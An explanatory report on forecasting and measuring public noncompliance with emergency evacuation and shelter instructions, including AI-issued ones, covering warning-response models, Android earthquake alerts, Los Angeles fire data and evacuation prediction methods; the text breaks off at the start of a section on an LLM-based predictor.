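# Predicting public noncompliance with AI-issued emergency instructions without manipulating people

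## How emergency warnings work and where AI comes in

An emergency warning tells the public about a danger close at hand, usually with an instruction such as to leave, stay indoors, boil water or get under a table. Some people who should follow the instruction will not, and some will never receive it. Officials need to estimate how many in advance so they can plan buses and shelter beds and decide when to issue the warning. AI systems now forecast floods and storms, help write messages, and send earthquake instructions to phones without going through an official. This raises the practical question of how to forecast people's responses to such an instruction, and the ethical question of how far anyone may go in wording it to improve the forecast.

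A small case from October 2026 raises both questions. When Hurricane Isaias came ashore on the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate graphic, made with a chatbot, of where it might hit the coast with a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports the story from Laura Myers, director of the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, who heard it from a meteorologist, so the account is not first-hand. Myers said the manager wanted people to focus on the risk in his county, and the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do, but it was not meteorologically accurate".

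His worry was reasonable, because people do ignore accurate warnings, and a vivid picture gets attention. But a picture of winds that no forecaster expects gets attention by making people believe something false, and it doesn't show the manager who would have stayed at home anyway. He could instead have estimated the response first, changed the plan where he expected a poor response (an earlier order, more buses), and then asked what an honest message could add.

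An *AI-issued instruction* is an emergency instruction to the public whose wording, target area or timing an AI system wholly or largely decided, whether or not a person approved it. The Alabama graphic falls just outside this definition because it showed a hazard and, as far as Bittle reports, included no instruction. *Noncompliance* is any departure from an instruction, whatever the cause, and the term implies no blame. It includes staying after being told to evacuate, leaving six hours late, missing the instruction because a phone was off, and leaving an area outside the danger zone without being told to (shadow evacuation).

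### Who issues warnings and orders

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), a review of more than 200 studies for the US government, divides a warning system into three parts: detection, management and response. Scientists watch the hazard, officials decide whether to warn and what to say, and the public responds. In the United States, different bodies usually do the first two jobs. The National Weather Service issues warnings about storms and floods but cannot order an evacuation. State law gives that power to the governor and, in most states, to mayors or the heads of counties as well. Emergency managers advise these officials and often send the message.

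Emergency messages differ in force. A warning gives information about a hazard, perhaps with advice. In a voluntary advisory, officials recommend that people leave but accept that some will stay. They often aim it at people who need more time or live in mobile homes. In a mandatory order, officials use their legal authority to direct everyone in a named zone to leave. Refusal is an offence in many states, but police rarely remove people by force. Officials usually close roads and warn those who stay that rescuers may not come. California officials use the terms "evacuation warning" and "evacuation order" where others say voluntary and mandatory. Anyone comparing how well people followed two instructions has to check first that they were the same kind, because officials allow people to stay under a voluntary advisory.

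To reach phones, an American agency writes its message in the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, a federal gateway that passes it to mobile networks and broadcasters. Cell towers then send a wireless emergency alert to every compatible phone in the target area, without needing phone numbers or sign-ups. The basic alert is limited to 90 characters and the extended one, which newer phones can show, to 360 (Snair, Miller and Erwin, *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*). Agencies also use broadcast messages, social media and commercial systems, which many counties buy and which often reach only residents who have registered. Alabama's governor activated a statewide system with phone, text and broadcast warnings in August 2026, two months before the hurricane (*Governor Ivey activates statewide disaster alert system*, Opelika-Auburn News, 2026).

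A length limit does not guarantee a clear message. Snair and his co-writers print a sample alert from an invented county about an ammonia leak after a train derailment. It contains the sentence "All persons in ERZ must initiate SIP protocols immediately". SIP stands for shelter in place, which means going indoors and staying there. The sample is also over the limit, at about 370 characters. People who write alerts rarely have much time, either. In Rolling Stone's *Inside the Unregulated Patchwork*, a former sender of alerts describes colleagues who froze when they had to press the button.

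### From receiving a warning to acting on it

People can drop out at any of several steps between receiving an emergency alert and acting on it. In the standard account, by Mileti and Sorensen, a person must first receive the warning, which fails if the siren is out of earshot or the television is background noise. The person must then understand it, and people can interpret the same warning differently. "Flood" may suggest a wall of water to one resident and ankle-deep water to another, and a 50% chance strikes some people as certain and others as unlikely. Next, the person must believe that the warning is real and accurate, and then recognize that it applies to them, which they may not do if they think "it can't happen to me." Finally, the person must decide what to do and do it. Even someone who has firmly decided to leave may not go if, for example, they can't find their cat.

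Throughout the warning process, people check what they have been told. They phone relatives, look out of the window and switch channels, which researchers call milling. Mileti and Sorensen consider this normal and attribute it to a shortage of information. In their reading of the research, officials rarely overwhelm the public with information, and people usually want more.

Suppose nine people in ten get through each of six steps: receive, understand, believe, apply to oneself, decide, act. Then only about 53% (0.9 to the sixth power) act, even though each step loses just a tenth of the people who reach it. This formula isn't suitable for forecasting, because real people skip some steps and repeat others. But it shows why it is hard to infer the cause of a low compliance rate (the share of people covered by an instruction who do what it asks in time). If half a town stays after an evacuation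 order, the cause may be distrust of the mayor or a small loss at every step.

Mileti and Sorensen sort the variables that influence how people respond to a warning into two groups. *Sender factors* are the message itself, the channel, how often officials repeat it, and who the named source is. *Receiver factors* are the recipient's surroundings (such as rain or neighbours packing), social position (such as family, money, having a car, age, language, and being asleep or at work), psychology (knowledge, past experience, stress) and physical condition. The most effective messages were specific about place, time, danger and action, consistent and certain in tone, repeated over several channels, and attributed to a panel of officials and experts. All of this evidence predates mobile phone alerts. Mileti and Sorensen also found few studies of why some people never hear a warning, and most of those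 were simple statistics from single disasters.

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes the same process in more detail, and most later work on evacuation borrows from it. The model starts with three inputs: environmental cues such as smoke or a roaring wind, social cues such as a neighbour loading a van, and warnings. Each input must pass through three mostly automatic processes: exposure, attention and comprehension. Before a tornado at Saragosa, Texas, many residents were not exposed to the warnings because an English-language radio station broadcast them and the town listened to Spanish-language stations.

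The information people take in shapes three core perceptions. *Threat perception* is what they expect to happen to them, such as death, injury, damage or disruption. *Protective action perception* is how well they think an action would work and how much money, time, effort, skill and help from others it would require. *Stakeholder perception* is what they think of each party involved, particularly its expertise, trustworthiness and responsibility. People then use these perceptions to work through five decisions.

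| Stage | The question a person has to answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to? | Belief in the threat |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to take protective action? | Motivation to protect oneself |
| Protective action search | What can be done to achieve protection? | A set of options |
| Protective action assessment | What is the best method of protection? | A plan |
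| Protective action implementation | Does protective action need to be taken now? | The response |

A person who cannot answer one of these questions looks for more information, asking what they need to know, where they can get it and whether they need it now. They don't leave while they are searching. Lindell and Perry warn that an ambiguous message can keep people searching until it is too late. They give the example of a notice to boil drinking water that doesn't say whether to boil water for ice, brushing teeth or washing vegetables too. Someone who has answered all five questions may still be unable to leave because they have no car, nowhere safe to go, or a child across town, but the figures don't distinguish them from someone who refused.

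Lindell and Perry also hold that panic is rare and that people respond badly more often because they lack information than because they reason poorly. If so, the first remedy for poor compliance is a fuller instruction, and a scarier one would help less than officials tend to suppose. Their model has gaps, and they concede that it is still not entirely clear what motivates people to protect themselves. The stakeholders in the model are authorities, scientists, news media, employers and households, with no software among them. A forecaster can add people's opinion of an AI system as another stakeholder perception, which seems the natural place for it, but the model comes with no data on how much weight to give it. The correlations Lindell and Perry report between opinions of stakeholders and action concern long-term precautions, such as preparing a house for earthquakes, rather than urgent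 ones, such as evacuating before a hurricane.

### Four degrees of AI involvement

AI systems can forecast the hazard, draft or translate the message, recommend an order to an official, or issue the instruction automatically. Officials have less control over what reaches the public in the later roles on this list.

AI is now routinely used to forecast disasters. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) reports that Google's models predict river floods up to seven days ahead in about 150 countries and cyclones up to 15 days ahead, and that their three-day cyclone forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. These are Google's own figures. An extra day matters a good deal to anyone planning an evacuation, but an official still reads the forecast and decides what to tell people.

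Emergency managers also use AI to draft warnings, though often unofficially. Most emergency agencies bar their staff from using generative AI, according to Bittle, but Myers and most other experts think its use is probably already pervasive in state and local offices. Hundreds of companies sell AI tools to emergency managers. The tools are attractive because a language model can turn jargon like that in the ammonia alert into plain English or Spanish in seconds. Snair and his co-writers, who describe developing a drafting tool, find that managers start out sceptical and warm to AI once they have used it, but remain concerned about accuracy and cultural sensitivity. Readers may be easier to win over, since a University of Texas team found that people often rated AI-written messages as more credible than human ones (Texas Connect, 2025), though that credibility would not have helped in the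 Alabama case.

There are fewer examples of AI recommending an order. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a Virginia Tech case study that drew on workshops with American emergency managers, describes the closest one, using AI to optimise evacuation routes. Choosing a route is a smaller decision than advising a mayor to evacuate a town, and the managers insisted that AI should supplement human judgement when lives are at stake.

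SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, found AI strong at well-defined tasks with plenty of data but not yet well suited to unfamiliar situations or moral trade-offs. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the doubt about unfamiliar situations may already be out of date, but the doubt about moral trade-offs holds up better. Whoever orders an evacuation accepts some deaths on the road and among frail patients being moved, as well as a great deal of lost income, in exchange for fewer drownings. A more accurate model does not settle who should make that decision.

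### Android Earthquake Alerts

Automatic warnings already go out on a huge scale for one hazard, earthquakes. Google began sending alerts based on phone detections in April 2021, starting in New Zealand and Greece. Stogaitis (2025) explains in *Android Earthquake Alerts* that a phone lying still can sense an earthquake's first, faster and weaker wave with its accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the screen. The phone then sends a signal and its rough location to Google's servers. The servers combine signals from many phones, estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude, and try to alert people before the slower, more destructive wave arrives.

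Android's earthquake warning system sends two main kinds of alert. "BeAware" is an ordinary notification for light shaking. "TakeAction" overrides do-not-disturb, fills the screen and makes a loud noise. Its text is either "Protect yourself" or "Drop, cover, and hold on", according to *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (Timmer, 2025). In the three earthquakes that Stogaitis uses as examples, the first alert went out between 8 and 18 seconds after the ground began to move, which was too soon for an official to approve it. People at Google wrote the words beforehand, but the software chooses the recipients and the moment, so the instruction is AI-issued if the software counts as AI. Matias and Brandt include it among Google's AI work, but Timmer describes it as matching phone signals to a physical model of seismic waves, which is very different from what a chatbot does.

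*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the main published record of the system. Over three years, the system sent alerts in 98 countries, for about 60 earthquakes and 18 million alerts a month. By the end of March 2024 it had alerted people to 1,279 events, of which three, or about one in 430, were false. Timmer attributes two of these to thunderstorms and the third to an alert from a different system that made many phones vibrate at once. *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (Agência Brasil, 2025) reports a later false alarm, in February 2025, when phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro received alerts of an offshore earthquake that Brazil's seismic network never detected.

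Missed alerts are a bigger worry than false alarms. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) showed that shaking varies so much from place to place that users should expect more misses than false alarms, even when the system gets the earthquake right. In Türkiye in February 2023, Google's system estimated a magnitude 7.8 earthquake at 4.5 to 4.9. It sent only 469 of its louder TakeAction alerts, although some ten million people could have had one, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. About half a million phones got the quieter alert, which would have woken hardly anyone at 04:17. A crude count of people who failed to take cover would include those who slept through it, even though they hadn't disobeyed any instruction. Google has since changed the algorithm, and in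 a simulation of the same earthquake the new version sent TakeAction alerts to ten million people.

Google ran a voluntary survey of people who received its earthquake alerts, and 1,555,006 responded between February 2023 and April 2024, according to *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes* (Dumé, 2025). Of those who replied, 85% had felt shaking; 36% got the alert before it, 28% during and 23% after. Stogaitis reports that the most common response to a TakeAction alert was to drop, cover and hold on, but gives no percentage, and the most common of several responses can be well under half. People who choose to answer a survey are also likely to be more engaged, and people trapped under rubble can't answer. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, studied a magnitude 6.2 earthquake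 off Türkiye in April 2025, when the system alerted over 16 million users. They found, again from users' own feedback, that recipients were "highly likely" to protect themselves or warn others.

The system's largest recent test came on 24 June 2026, when two earthquakes above magnitude 7 killed more than 2,000 people in Venezuela. It sent 11.4 million alerts, including 1.4 million with instructions to take protective action (Simon, 2026, *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*). Mostafa Mousavi, one of the system's developers, told Simon that such alerts give people time to rush out of a building or find shelter. But the standard on-screen instruction is to drop where you are, so someone who ran out of a weak brick house and survived would strictly count as noncompliant.

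None of this closely resembles an evacuation order. Google's surveys concern an instruction that takes seconds to follow, costs nothing and leaves no time to consult anyone. A family told to evacuate has hours to doubt the order, check it against the television and the neighbours, and consider the cost of a motel. Mileti and Sorensen, and Lindell and Perry, studied that kind of decision, but with people giving the orders. There is almost no direct evidence on whether households leave home when an AI system chose or issued the order. For now, a forecaster has to start from how people responded to human officials and adjust for the AI, though the size and even the direction of that adjustment are uncertain.

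## Measuring how many people followed past instructions

A forecaster who starts from past responses to human officials needs to know how many people followed their instructions. Alert systems log the time and area of an evacuation order but not who left, so researchers estimate the compliance rate afterwards from surveys, phone locations or traffic counts. Each source omits some people, and a model trained on it will omit them too.

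### Surveys, phone locations and traffic counts

Researchers can learn why people stayed only from surveys, but the people who answer them are rarely typical. *Hurricane Evacuation Decision Making in Pinellas County* (Dunn, Ibarcena Woll and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,324 survey responses from one Florida county about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck thirteen days apart in autumn 2024. About three-quarters of respondents were women, compared with 52% of the county's residents, and 1.4% were Black, compared with 8.8% of residents. The survey ran from April to August 2025, so people were recalling decisions they had made roughly six to eleven months earlier. Local emergency managers helped distribute the survey, so it probably over-represents residents who already follow their advice.

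Online panels are biased in a different way, because their respondents tend to be younger, better educated and more connected than the public. For *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior*, Polock, Dutta and Das (2026) surveyed paid online respondents in three western states and kept 853 of 1,312 responses after quality checks. They warn against reading their results as population rates.

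Respondents can also be wrong about whether officials told them to leave. In *Awareness and Action*, Stopa and Schumacher (2025) built a database of every evacuation order in Florida during Hurricane Ian in 2022 and compared it with survey answers. Among respondents under an order, 44% did not know it. A survey limited to people who *think* they were under an order leaves out this group, so its compliance rate comes out too high.

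Phone location data covers far more people and records when they moved. *Evacuation destination choices during Hurricane Ian*, a 2026 analysis of GPS data, uses 2.3 billion records from 9.2 million devices. The researchers dropped any device with fewer than 150 location points. This avoids guessing movements from too little data, but it favours heavy phone users, and phones that went dead in the storm are more likely to be excluded.

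*Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data* (2026), which studies a 2025 typhoon in the Philippines, notes that when a phone vanishes from the data, its owner may have lost power, lost the local cell tower or evacuated to somewhere without coverage. The study therefore reports a range, which is a sensible way to handle missing phones. Suppose that, of 1,000 phones in an evacuation zone, 500 are still at home, 300 are elsewhere and 200 have disappeared. The share who left is between 30% and 50%. Discarding the missing phones gives 37.5%, which looks precise but may be far off.

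Traffic counts can measure evacuation without relying on anyone's phone or memory. *Evacuation Traffic Prediction for Dynamic Transportation Networks over Multiple Hurricanes* (2026) uses hourly counts from Florida highways over the ten days up to each landfall, alongside estimates of the population under orders. But a counter records vehicles rather than households, and one household may take two cars while another gets a lift. The counts also include drivers who left without being told to, which inflates apparent compliance. People who went to a cousin's house a few streets away never pass a highway counter.

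### The Los Angeles fires of January 2025

Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues (2026), in *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data*, measured compliance in the Palisades and Eaton fires from the number of Facebook users with location services switched on. Meta, which owns Facebook, releases these counts for map squares (tiles) about 2.4 km on a side, in eight-hour windows. The baseline for each tile is its average count over 45 days before the fires. The formula is

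compliance rate = (baseline users − users during the fire) ÷ baseline users

and the rate is zero if the count rose. A tile that normally has 400 users and has 160 during the fire scores 60%. To get one figure per tile, Jiang and colleagues took the window from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on January 8, the day after both fires started, when the orders covered the largest area.

Evacuation rates ranged from 0% to 95% across tiles. They were highest next to the fires and fell with distance (correlation of −0.48). Over time, rates peaked at about 60% in the Palisades evacuation zones and about 40% in the Eaton zones.

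The distant tiles at the bottom of that range, at 0 to 9.8%, were only under a warning, which is voluntary in California, so their low rates aren't evidence of defiance. The formula also measures net change in population, which is only a proxy for obedience. Someone who normally commutes into a tile but stays home because their workplace is closed lowers the count as an evacuee would, and so does a resident whose phone has died. Power cuts and patchy phone service affected parts of the area that night. Evacuees arriving from a neighboring tile raise the count.

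### How a late order looks like low compliance

Lake Avenue divides Altadena, an unincorporated community north of Pasadena. The Eaton fire began nearby at about 6:15 p.m. on January 7. According to Los Angeles County's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), a review by the consultancy Citygate, the first evacuation orders for zones east of Lake Avenue went out at 7:26 p.m., and orders for two more zones just east of the avenue followed at 9:00 p.m. The zones to the west got their order at 3:25 a.m. the next morning.

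Jiang and colleagues give the gap between the eastern and western evacuation orders as seven hours in one place and nine in another. By the county's log, the gap was eight hours, counting from the first eastern order. The nine-hour figure is the time from ignition to the western order, and the seven-hour figure comes from dating the eastern order to 8 p.m. They also count 17 deaths in the Eaton fire, all west of Lake Avenue. A later state-commissioned timeline, quoted in Firehouse's *Timelines of Historic CA Wildfires Determined by UL Fire Safety Researchers*, gives 19 deaths, and LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds ‘no failure’ by officials* reports that all but one were west of the avenue.

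Whether anyone was to blame for the delay is still disputed. Citygate found that the wind had grounded all aircraft, that commanders learned of the westward spread only at about 2:18 a.m., and that the order went out before the main front crossed Lake Avenue at around 5:13 a.m. But an earlier review, summarised by Los Angeles County, dates the first confirmed building fire west of the avenue to 12:55 a.m. WBHM's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* reports an Associated Press analysis that found some Altadena orders came long after houses had burned down. *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* reports that a state audit released in December 2026 also cited delayed evacuation alerts. A forecaster doesn't have to resolve this dispute, because the time of the order is not in doubt.

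The order for West Altadena came at 3:25 a.m., so a family asleep there at 2 a.m. was not disobeying it, yet a population count shows them at home just as it would show people who had refused to go. The Los Angeles Times' *‘We were 100% alone’* (2025) describes one couple there who stayed because no order had come and fled when the fire reached them. Their son, Justin Chapman, said, "I went to sleep that night thinking our house would be OK." The data's eight-hour windows add another problem. The window that contains the order began almost three and a half hours before it, so residents who left during those hours are counted as complying with an order that had not yet been issued. In Jiang and colleagues' data, departures from West Altadena rose only after the order and peaked in the following window.

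Jiang and colleagues recognise that the late, overnight order held the numbers down. A model trained on their figures could easily miss it. They flag eleven tiles as hotspots of high damage and low evacuation, six of them in West Altadena, and find that the flagged tiles have more residents who are non-white or have no degree. Give a model those social variables and the compliance rate, leave out the time of the order, and it will learn that such neighbourhoods tend to ignore instructions. In the next fire it would predict refusal where the actual remedy is an earlier order. (The flag is also looser than it sounds. It marks any tile whose damage rate exceeds its evacuation rate, so a tile that 70% of people left would qualify if the damage came to 80%.)

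A dataset should store the time of the order with every observation and treat compliance before that time as undefined, because a zero would falsely record noncompliance with an order that had not yet been issued.

### What privacy protection costs

A map of who stayed and who left could show burglars which houses are empty, or show police who refused a mandatory order. Meta therefore releases totals for each map tile. It withholds counts below ten, adds random noise to the counts during the crisis, and smooths each tile by blending in its neighbours, giving closer ones more weight.

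Noise distorts small counts the most. An error of five users shifts the compliance rate by 25 percentage points in a tile that normally has 20 users, but by only half a point in a tile that normally has 1,000. Smoothing blurs sharp boundaries, which makes it harder to compare what happened on either side of an avenue.

Withholding low counts can make the departure rate look too low, because a small tile can drop out of the data when nearly everyone has left it. Jiang and colleagues excluded tiles with more than 14% of values missing and filled the other gaps with the average of the same window on the day before and the day after. For their main measurement of the Eaton fire, the day-before window fell before the fire had started. If a tile normally has 40 users, but has six during the fire and ten a day later, the true departure rate is 85%. With the six withheld and replaced by 25, the average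 of 40 and 10, the calculated rate drops to 37.5%. This probably matters little in dense Altadena but a good deal in sparsely populated canyons.

Device-level GPS data avoid these distortions but carry more privacy risk. Removing names does not fully solve the problem, because a phone's overnight location usually reveals whose it is. Tile totals are good enough for estimating how many buses a district needs. Anyone who wants to know why particular households stayed would do better to ask them, with their consent, than to buy their location data.

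### Rates from recent hurricanes

Evacuation rates for hurricanes also vary widely, even though hurricanes, unlike a fire at night, give days of notice. Satchit Balsari of Harvard Medical School said in Harvard Gazette's *Amid Hurricane Milton’s devastation, a sliver of good news* (2024) that 80 to 90% of people left some key mandatory zones during Milton, mostly on Florida's coast, compared with about 45 to 50% further inland. If the inland areas were outside the mandatory zones, many of those people left without an order, so their departures don't measure compliance.

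In the Pinellas survey, 67.5% of respondents stayed home for Helene and 28.8% for Milton. Both figures include people who had not been told to evacuate, so neither is a noncompliance rate. The mandatory order for Helene covered mobile homes and Zone A, and only about a quarter of those who stayed (219 people) lived in either. About 42% of the sample (about 556 people) said they lived in Zone A, so very roughly 60% of those under the order left.

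In the same survey, only 15.1% of those who stayed home for Helene also stayed for Milton, which is a good reason not to apply any rate from one storm to the next. Their age, income and distance from the sea had hardly changed in the thirteen days between the storms, but they had just been through a flood, and the county had extended its order to Zones B and C. For Ian, 44% of the respondents under an order did not know about it, so at most 56% could have left because of it.

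### Sorting noncompliance by cause

A forecaster who knows that 40% stayed still doesn't know whether to send buses or a clearer message. Sorting the causes takes several steps.

Researchers first use the alert log to establish who was under which order, and from when. This excludes the Altadena couple, who had no order to disobey. Researchers then use phone data to divide the remaining population into people who left in time, left late, stayed or disappeared from the record. Finally, they survey a random sample of those who left late or stayed, and work through the causes below in order.

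| Cause | What to establish | Data that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached | Did the instruction arrive in time to act on? | Alert log and network outages, checked against a survey |
| Not understood | Can the person say what it asked, and of whom? | Survey or interview, with the original wording |
| Not believed | Did they think it was true and applied to them? | Survey; social media for rumours at the time |
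| Unable to go | Did they have transport, health, money and an open road? | Survey, dispatch records, requests for help, road closures |
| Chose to stay | Could they have gone, and decided against it? | Interview |
| Left late | Did they set out after the safe period? | Phone locations with the time of the order; interview for the reason |

The main cause is the first one that applies, because someone who never received the order couldn't have judged whether it was true. The later answers are still worth recording, since someone who missed the alert may also have no car, so a louder siren alone wouldn't enable them to leave.

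The Eaton fire provided examples of most of these. The county's summary describes older residents who were not monitoring alerts, others who may have had trouble moving, and homeowners who trusted their garden hoses or would not abandon a house that had been in the family for generations. It also says that a phrase spread on social media, "The fire is moving east", made some people west of Lake Avenue reluctant to leave, though it had been accurate earlier in the evening. A survey that offered only "I didn't think I was in danger" would group people who relied on that phrase with people who had never heard of the order.

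No single dataset fills the whole table. The Fire Safety Research Institute's *Southern California Fires Incident Analysis Report*, published in October 2026, combined resident surveys and interviews with dispatch records, radio traffic and vehicle locations. Combining so many sources is expensive and leaves some answers missing, because the people who died can't explain why they were still at home. Researchers also usually can't match an anonymous phone to a survey response, so they have to combine the sources by area, using phone data to estimate how many people stayed and surveys to estimate what share stayed for each cause.

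Humans decided to issue every evacuation order in these datasets. An AI system that issues instructions could log the exact wording, area and time of each one, which would make the first step easier. Wireless emergency alerts would still provide no record of which phones displayed them, so researchers would have to ask people whether they received the instruction, as they do now. Researchers would also need to ask recipients who they thought had sent it, because otherwise they could not separate distrust of the software from distrust of the county.

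## Forecasting who will stay

A forecaster can compare the people who left in past emergencies with those who stayed, and use the differences to predict who will stay next time. Most of the evidence comes from hurricanes. Huang, Lindell and Prater (2016), in *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, pooled 38 studies of real evacuations and 11 of what people said they would do in an imagined storm. People were consistently more likely to leave if they had received an official warning, lived in a mobile home or a high-risk area, saw the weather worsen or other people going, or expected the storm to harm them badly. Age, income and other demographic traits had weaker effects.

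### What predicts leaving

Huang (2014), in *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita*, published an earlier version of the analysis that included the size of each effect, expressed as a correlation from −1 to 1. If half the households in a county receive a warning and half of all households leave, a correlation of 0.36 means that 68% of warned households and 32% of unwarned households leave, a gap of 36 percentage points. At a correlation of 0.01, the gap is one point.

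| Factor | Average correlation with leaving | Number of real-evacuation results |
|---|---|---|
| Official warning | 0.36 | 16 |
| Seeing friends or neighbours leave | 0.32 | 8 |
| Expecting death or injury | 0.22 | 6 |
| Living in a risk area | 0.17 | 18 |
| Seeing storm conditions | 0.17 | 2 |
| Being female | 0.08 | 21 |
| Strength of the hurricane | 0.07 | 8 |
| Earlier hurricane experience | 0.02 | 17 |
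| Income | 0.01 | 27 |
| Age | −0.01 | 22 |
| Owning one's home | −0.10 | 24 |

Huang's "official warning" category mixes weather warnings with voluntary and mandatory orders. McCaffrey, Wilson and Konar (2018) separated the two orders in a wildfire study, summarised by PreventionWeb, of 759 people in three American counties. A voluntary order cut the odds of waiting to see what happened, rather than leaving early, by 60%, and a mandatory order cut them by 96%. So if 100 people would otherwise wait for every 100 who leave early, a mandatory order would reduce that to 4 for every 100. The odds of staying to defend the house fell by 65% and 91% respectively. These figures probably overstate the effect of orders somewhat, because officials issue orders where the danger is greatest and people who left have more reason to remember receiving one.

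Seeing neighbours leave predicts evacuation almost as well as an official warning does, but it is little help to someone forecasting before anyone has left.

People's beliefs about the danger matter too. In *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?*, which used an imagined hurricane, the strongest predictors of intending to leave were believing that leaving would prevent harm and fearing injury at home. Roxane Cohen Silver, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and her colleagues surveyed more than 1,600 Floridians in the 60 hours before Hurricane Irma and again a few weeks later. She reports on PreventionWeb that the strongest predictor in their initial analysis was people's own sense of risk, which did not always match the official risk zones. Her respondents described their fears before they knew how the storm would turn out, so this is better evidence than most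 surveys offer.

The variables Huang pooled include neither pets nor disability. Taylor (2015), one of the Australian studies reviewed in *Are we joining the One Health dots?*, found that pets affect whether people leave, where they go and how many trips they make. Travers (2022), in the same review, studied emergency responders and found that owners ignored warnings or tried to enter the danger area to rescue an animal. On disability, Nakai, Oe and Nagayama (2024), in *Factors related to evacuation intention*, surveyed people with mental illness in Japanese group homes. Of the 110 who gave usable answers, 85 (77%) intended to leave if ordered to evacuate. But only about a quarter of the residents replied, and a resident who intends to leave may still need someone to drive.

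Income's correlations in the table range from −0.21 to 0.33, so the average of 0.01 doesn't show that income is irrelevant. *The Association between Socioeconomic Status and Race/Ethnicity with Home Evacuation* reports that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 41% of Lower Manhattan residents with household incomes below $25,000 left home, compared with 86% of those with $150,000 or more. *Modeling evacuation decisions in the 2019 Kincade fire in California* (Kuligowski, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) also reports that income influenced the decision. A forecaster should therefore keep income in the model, and preferably measure what it buys, such as a car or somewhere to stay.

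### Common beliefs with weak support

On average, having lived through a hurricane barely predicts whether someone will leave. The experience probably teaches some people when to go and others to ride it out. Fear of traffic jams is little better as a predictor. Its average correlation with leaving was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if anything, people who feared traffic jams were more likely to leave.

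The evidence on whether older people refuse to leave is more mixed. *Predictors for evacuation prior to disasters caused by natural hazards* (Mensour, 2024) summarizes a review by Thompson, Garfin and Silver (2017) of 83 articles, mostly about hurricanes and cyclones, which listed being young, female and white among the predictors of leaving. Huang's average for age is close to zero. Both reviews can be right, because 5 of Huang's 22 results showed older people significantly less likely to leave and the other 17 showed no significant difference. The effect of age may also depend on the situation. In *Factors Affecting Hurricane Evacuation Intentions* (2015), the intention to leave fell with age among people who imagined receiving an evacuation order, but rose with age among those who imagined only seeing a forecast.

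A storm's strength is more closely related to whether people say they would leave than to whether they do. Its correlation with leaving was 0.31 in studies of imagined hurricanes and 0.07 in studies of real ones, though part of the difference may arise because people in a real hurricane all face much the same storm. Official warnings showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.15 in imagined hurricanes and 0.36 in real ones. Forecasts based on surveys of intentions are therefore likely to give too much weight to the hurricane's category and too little to official warnings. However, Huang and colleagues found similar effects in real and imagined storms for 10 of the 17 variables they compared.

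### From logistic regression to machine learning

A forecaster has to combine these factors into one prediction. The standard tool is logistic regression:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a household leaves, each x is a fact about the household or its situation, and each b is a weight estimated from past evacuations. The right-hand side gives a score, and p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score).

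Suppose the starting value is −1.0, a mandatory order adds 1.6 and owning the home subtracts 0.4. A renter without an order scores −1.0 and has a 27% chance of leaving. An order raises the score to 0.6 and the chance to 65%. A homeowner under the same order scores 0.2 and has a 55% chance. Each factor in this basic model shifts the score by the same amount for everyone, so the model would miss the reversal in the effect of age unless the forecaster added a term combining age and order.

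*Hybrid choice models* add something nobody can observe directly, such as how much danger a person perceived. Statisticians call this a latent variable, and they estimate it with linked equations:

perceived risk = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + error

answer to survey question k = cₖ × perceived risk + error

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + d × perceived risk

Smoke outside the window, for example, raises perceived risk, which changes both the person's answer to "How likely did you think injury was?" and their chance of leaving. The model can therefore separate an order that works by alarming people from one that people follow however much risk they perceive. Huang's surveys after Katrina and Rita suggest that some people do follow orders this way, since official warnings had a direct effect on top of the damage people expected. But a forecaster cannot ask residents of a threatened town how frightened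 they will be tomorrow, so the model has to estimate their perceived risk from other facts.

Tree-based methods don't use a fixed formula. A decision tree splits people by a series of questions, such as whether they were under an order and then whether they owned their home, and makes a prediction for each final group. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. XGBoost adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. These methods can detect patterns that no one specified in advance, such as age mattering only for people under an order.

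That flexibility needs a lot of data, and evacuation surveys are small. *Predicting and Assessing Wildfire Evacuation Decision-Making Using Machine Learning* (Xu, Lovreglio and colleagues, 2023) compared seven machine-learning models with logistic regression on 270 Kincade Fire households, and a single decision tree performed best. Polock and colleagues used their 853 responses to predict whether people would leave early or late. Logistic regression was right 62% of the time, a random forest 58% and XGBoost 53%.

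### FLARE

Language models can use information that is hard to put into a formula. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Perceptions to Decisions*, give the example of a survey respondent who wrote "Extremely disabled from stroke". Their system, FLARE, predicts whether each respondent left or stayed during a wildfire. They built versions on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which much stronger models have since replaced.

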